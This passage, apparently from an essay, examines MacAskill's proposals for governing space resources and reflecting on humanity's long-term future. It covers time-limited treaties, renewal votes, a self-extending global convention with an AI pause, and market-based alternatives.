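MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is only one case, and the interim arrangement lasted about nine years.

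Other rules could take effect only when needed. For example, limits on the use of space could begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Sceptical governments might accept strict limits because they expected never to have to obey them. But a badly chosen threshold might never be reached, and people might neglect gradually growing dangers while waiting for it.

Lawmakers could also treat large steps into space differently from small ones. Any new space law could bar anyone from claiming resources outside the solar system without international agreement, and from travelling there except for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, he also suggests seeking agreement that the Outer Space Treaty already makes it illegal to seize space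 resources.

### A treaty on space resources

Suppose most governments sign a 20-year treaty. Each country may use a limited amount of sunlight and minerals within the solar system. Nobody may own anything there permanently, and nobody may send anything to another star except a scientific probe that inspectors have checked. The treaty lapses unless two-thirds of its members vote to renew it.

This leaves the largest questions open. After 20 years, people could still divide the stars equally, auction them or leave them alone. At Ord's rate, about 80 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach would have moved out of reach by then. The members could also correct the treaty when they renewed it, for example by protecting one of Jupiter's moons if scientists had found microbes under its ice.

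But the treaty would settle some matters before anyone voted on renewal. Only the governments that signed it would vote, while digital minds created during the 20 years might outnumber humans by the end and have no say.

The balance of power would change too. According to the summary of a podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The speakers also discuss the advantages of industrialising space first, including access to scarce orbits and more chances to learn from failure. Suppose two countries start with equally large space industries, and the treaty's limits leave room for both to grow. If one industry doubles every two years and the other every four, the first will be 32 times as large when the treaty comes up for renewal. The country with the larger industry will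 then have much less reason to renew, and the other will have little to offer it.

A lot also depends on what happens if the members do not renew. If every limit ends, countries will have had 20 years to prepare for a race that starts on a known date. If the limits continue until two-thirds of the members agree on a replacement, just over a third can keep the limits in force indefinitely. The members could allow two more years for negotiation, but would then face the same choice.

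If each vote had an independent 90 per cent chance of renewing the treaty, the treaty would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving the 49 votes needed to last a thousand years. With hundred-year terms it would need to survive only nine votes, which raises the chance to 39 per cent, but any mistake in the treaty could then last a century. If the inspectors mistakenly approved a probe that secretly carried the means to copy itself, no later vote could correct the mistake, because the settlement of space would already have begun.

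Governments may never sign such a treaty. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that work on space governance seems to have been very intractable. *How to make the future better* accepts that the relevant parties do not seriously discuss large-scale space settlement, presumably because they think it very unlikely within the next few decades. MacAskill expects them to have perhaps only a few years between realising that settlement is coming and seeing it happen.

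### A convention that can extend itself

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill argues that reflection could extend itself as a ruler's power does in "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the country that leads in AI has built a system with human-level abilities that does what people intend. The country then invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution, covering matters such as space resources and the rights of AIs. If the delegates find they need more time, they can adopt a one-year constitution and then negotiate again.

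The delegates could keep extending the process as new considerations came up. It might take months if they relied on AI advisers, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

MacAskill considers a one-month convention radical, but much easier to achieve than an agreement to reflect for centuries. He makes the same point about a one-month pause in AI development, which the leading country could carry out alone without losing its lead. People would also know more and have better advice when they decided whether to continue.

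The essay *Viatopia and Buy-In* gives another reason to expect support. It argues that most people are content once they have enough, so a rich society could satisfy them, prevent catastrophes and let them start to reflect more deeply on their own. This might reduce opposition to a delay, but contented people might also see no reason to think hard about distant galaxies, or to stop a determined minority from taking those galaxies.

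Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, defended a global convention as a way to protect later generations, largely because of climate change, so the idea does not depend on AI.

MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (26 January 2026) describes a less equal version. The United States would promise to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI progress passed a certain threshold. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when that had happened. Other countries could send delegates to the convention if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on AI, space, new weapons and digital minds, but the United States would probably have the final say. MacAskill calls this a very high-level sketch and does not plan to develop it further.

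One objection to a pause is that the leading country could take everything by carrying on. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its technology or attack first, and that political leaders would be uneasy about changes that might remove them from power. In *How to make the future better*, he adds that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is true for a government that would be satisfied with a modest share, but one that valued each additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two.

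Readers of the essay's forum version, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, doubted that reflection would lead to more reflection as power leads to more power. Rulers who want to keep power have a motive to extend it, and each success gives them more means to do so. Delegates who have reflected for a while may decide to stop, so something would have to make them want more time.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the convention starts with one month and each extension is twice as long as the period before. Ten extensions would bring the total to about 170 years. If the delegates have a 20 per cent chance of stopping too soon at each decision, they have an 11 per cent chance of getting that far. If that risk instead starts at 20 per cent and halves with each round of reflection, they have about a 65 per cent chance. MacAskill suggests that a little reflection could show people that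 they need much more, but nobody has tested this on decisions this important.

Another reader warned that people who want faster technological progress may oppose a short pause because they see it as the start of a very long one. Announcing that the pause is meant to be extended could therefore reduce the support that made it feasible. The reader did not recommend hiding the plan.

### Whether anyone could recognise a viatopia

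The definition describes a society that is likely to succeed but doesn't explain how to create one. MacAskill answers that people can recognise some useful conditions in advance, as lost travellers can recognise high ground.

Some conditions for choosing well are easier to check than others. People can measure wealth and estimate the risk of nuclear war. But to check whether better arguments win over time, they would already need to know which arguments are better. They could test their debate procedures on questions that events later settle, such as forecasts, and hope that the procedures that do well there also work in ethics.

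A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to talk of what "we" should do. The reader thought that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, and that hoping for a useful consensus is therefore utopian too. MacAskill's version requires less agreement than this objection suggests, because people can share power and trade without having the same goals. They would still have to agree on rules about who may take what, and they have not agreed on such rules for space.

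Another reader suggested that society should remain a viatopia forever and never treat any answer about how to live as final. This would protect people from a grand plan that seemed excellent to those who chose it but wasn't. But people who refused to use any galaxy while they might still learn something would never use one. They could instead settle a few galaxies at a time and treat each settlement as provisional, though they could not recover the resources they had already used.

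### What would have to be permanent

MacAskill wants the structures of a viatopia to be hard to overturn. The rule against permanent claims on other galaxies gives little protection against a reckless majority if a simple majority can repeal it, but if nobody can ever repeal it, the people who wrote it have made an irreversible commitment of their own. A reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* worried that the convention could also lead gradually to lock-in, through a constitution that binds the world for a month, then a year and then longer.

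In Wiblin's interview, MacAskill compares his approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions that left room for experiment. The comparison is a good reply up to a point, because a society can correct far more under a fixed procedure for changing laws than under a fixed set of laws. But procedures also favour some outcomes. The US Constitution gives every state the same number of senators regardless of population, and no amendment can take away a state's equal representation without its consent.

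A society could make its most important rules difficult to change without making them permanent. For example, it could require two votes ten years apart to repeal a rule, so that a brief panic could not overturn it. A majority that still wanted repeal after ten years could have it, even if repeal was a mistake.

### Markets and competing societies

People may not need to plan their deliberations at all. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued that markets are potentially the best route to viatopia because no one has to define the best future in advance. Under this proposal, governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax activities that harm others. The commenter appealed to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which describe what markets achieve under ideal conditions.

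Another commenter replied that these theorems prove less than the first commenter suggested. Under the first theorem, ideal markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but this can be true even when one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor. Under the second, markets can reach any such outcome if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way, so getting a good outcome may depend mostly on the redistribution. The first commenter agreed that redistribution matters, but thought existing tax and welfare systems might be able to grow with the economy.

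Selling galaxies would raise further difficulties. Buyers pay for what they want now, so an auction could give most of the universe to people who had never thought about how to use it. Digital minds that belong to someone else would have no money to bid. Governments could tax owners who make such minds suffer, but would first need to know which programs can suffer. Markets would at least let owners try different uses, whereas a single plan might repeat one mistake everywhere. Governments could also lease resources for a fixed term instead of selling them, so that today's buyers would not decide for everyone who comes later.

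The same commenter on markets also suggested an evolutionary approach. Many kinds of civilisation would exist and change, under conditions that made those whose members lived best the most likely to spread. Someone would have to create those conditions. Otherwise, healthier and better-fed people could lose their land to more numerous ones, as happened when early farmers spread. To reward societies for how well their members lived, people would also need a way to measure welfare, including that of minds very unlike their own.

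A commenter on the shorter version of *How to make the future better* doubted that competition would keep improving people's values. They accepted that decentralised power has apparently helped moral progress in the past, but argued that AI systems designed to persuade might replace human debate and break whatever process produced that progress. They added that a sufficiently wise ruler could deliberately create a new process. They also thought that taking over the world with AI might require less desire to dominate others and more technical understanding than past dictators needed, so such a ruler's values might be no worse than average.

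MacAskill's worry about isolated rulers applies even to a ruler who starts out wise. If everyone around her depends on her, they may stop telling her when she is wrong. Competing societies can keep criticising one another, as long as AI persuasion does not drown out the criticism. They would still need a common rule about launches, because if one society launched, the others could not undo it by setting a better example.
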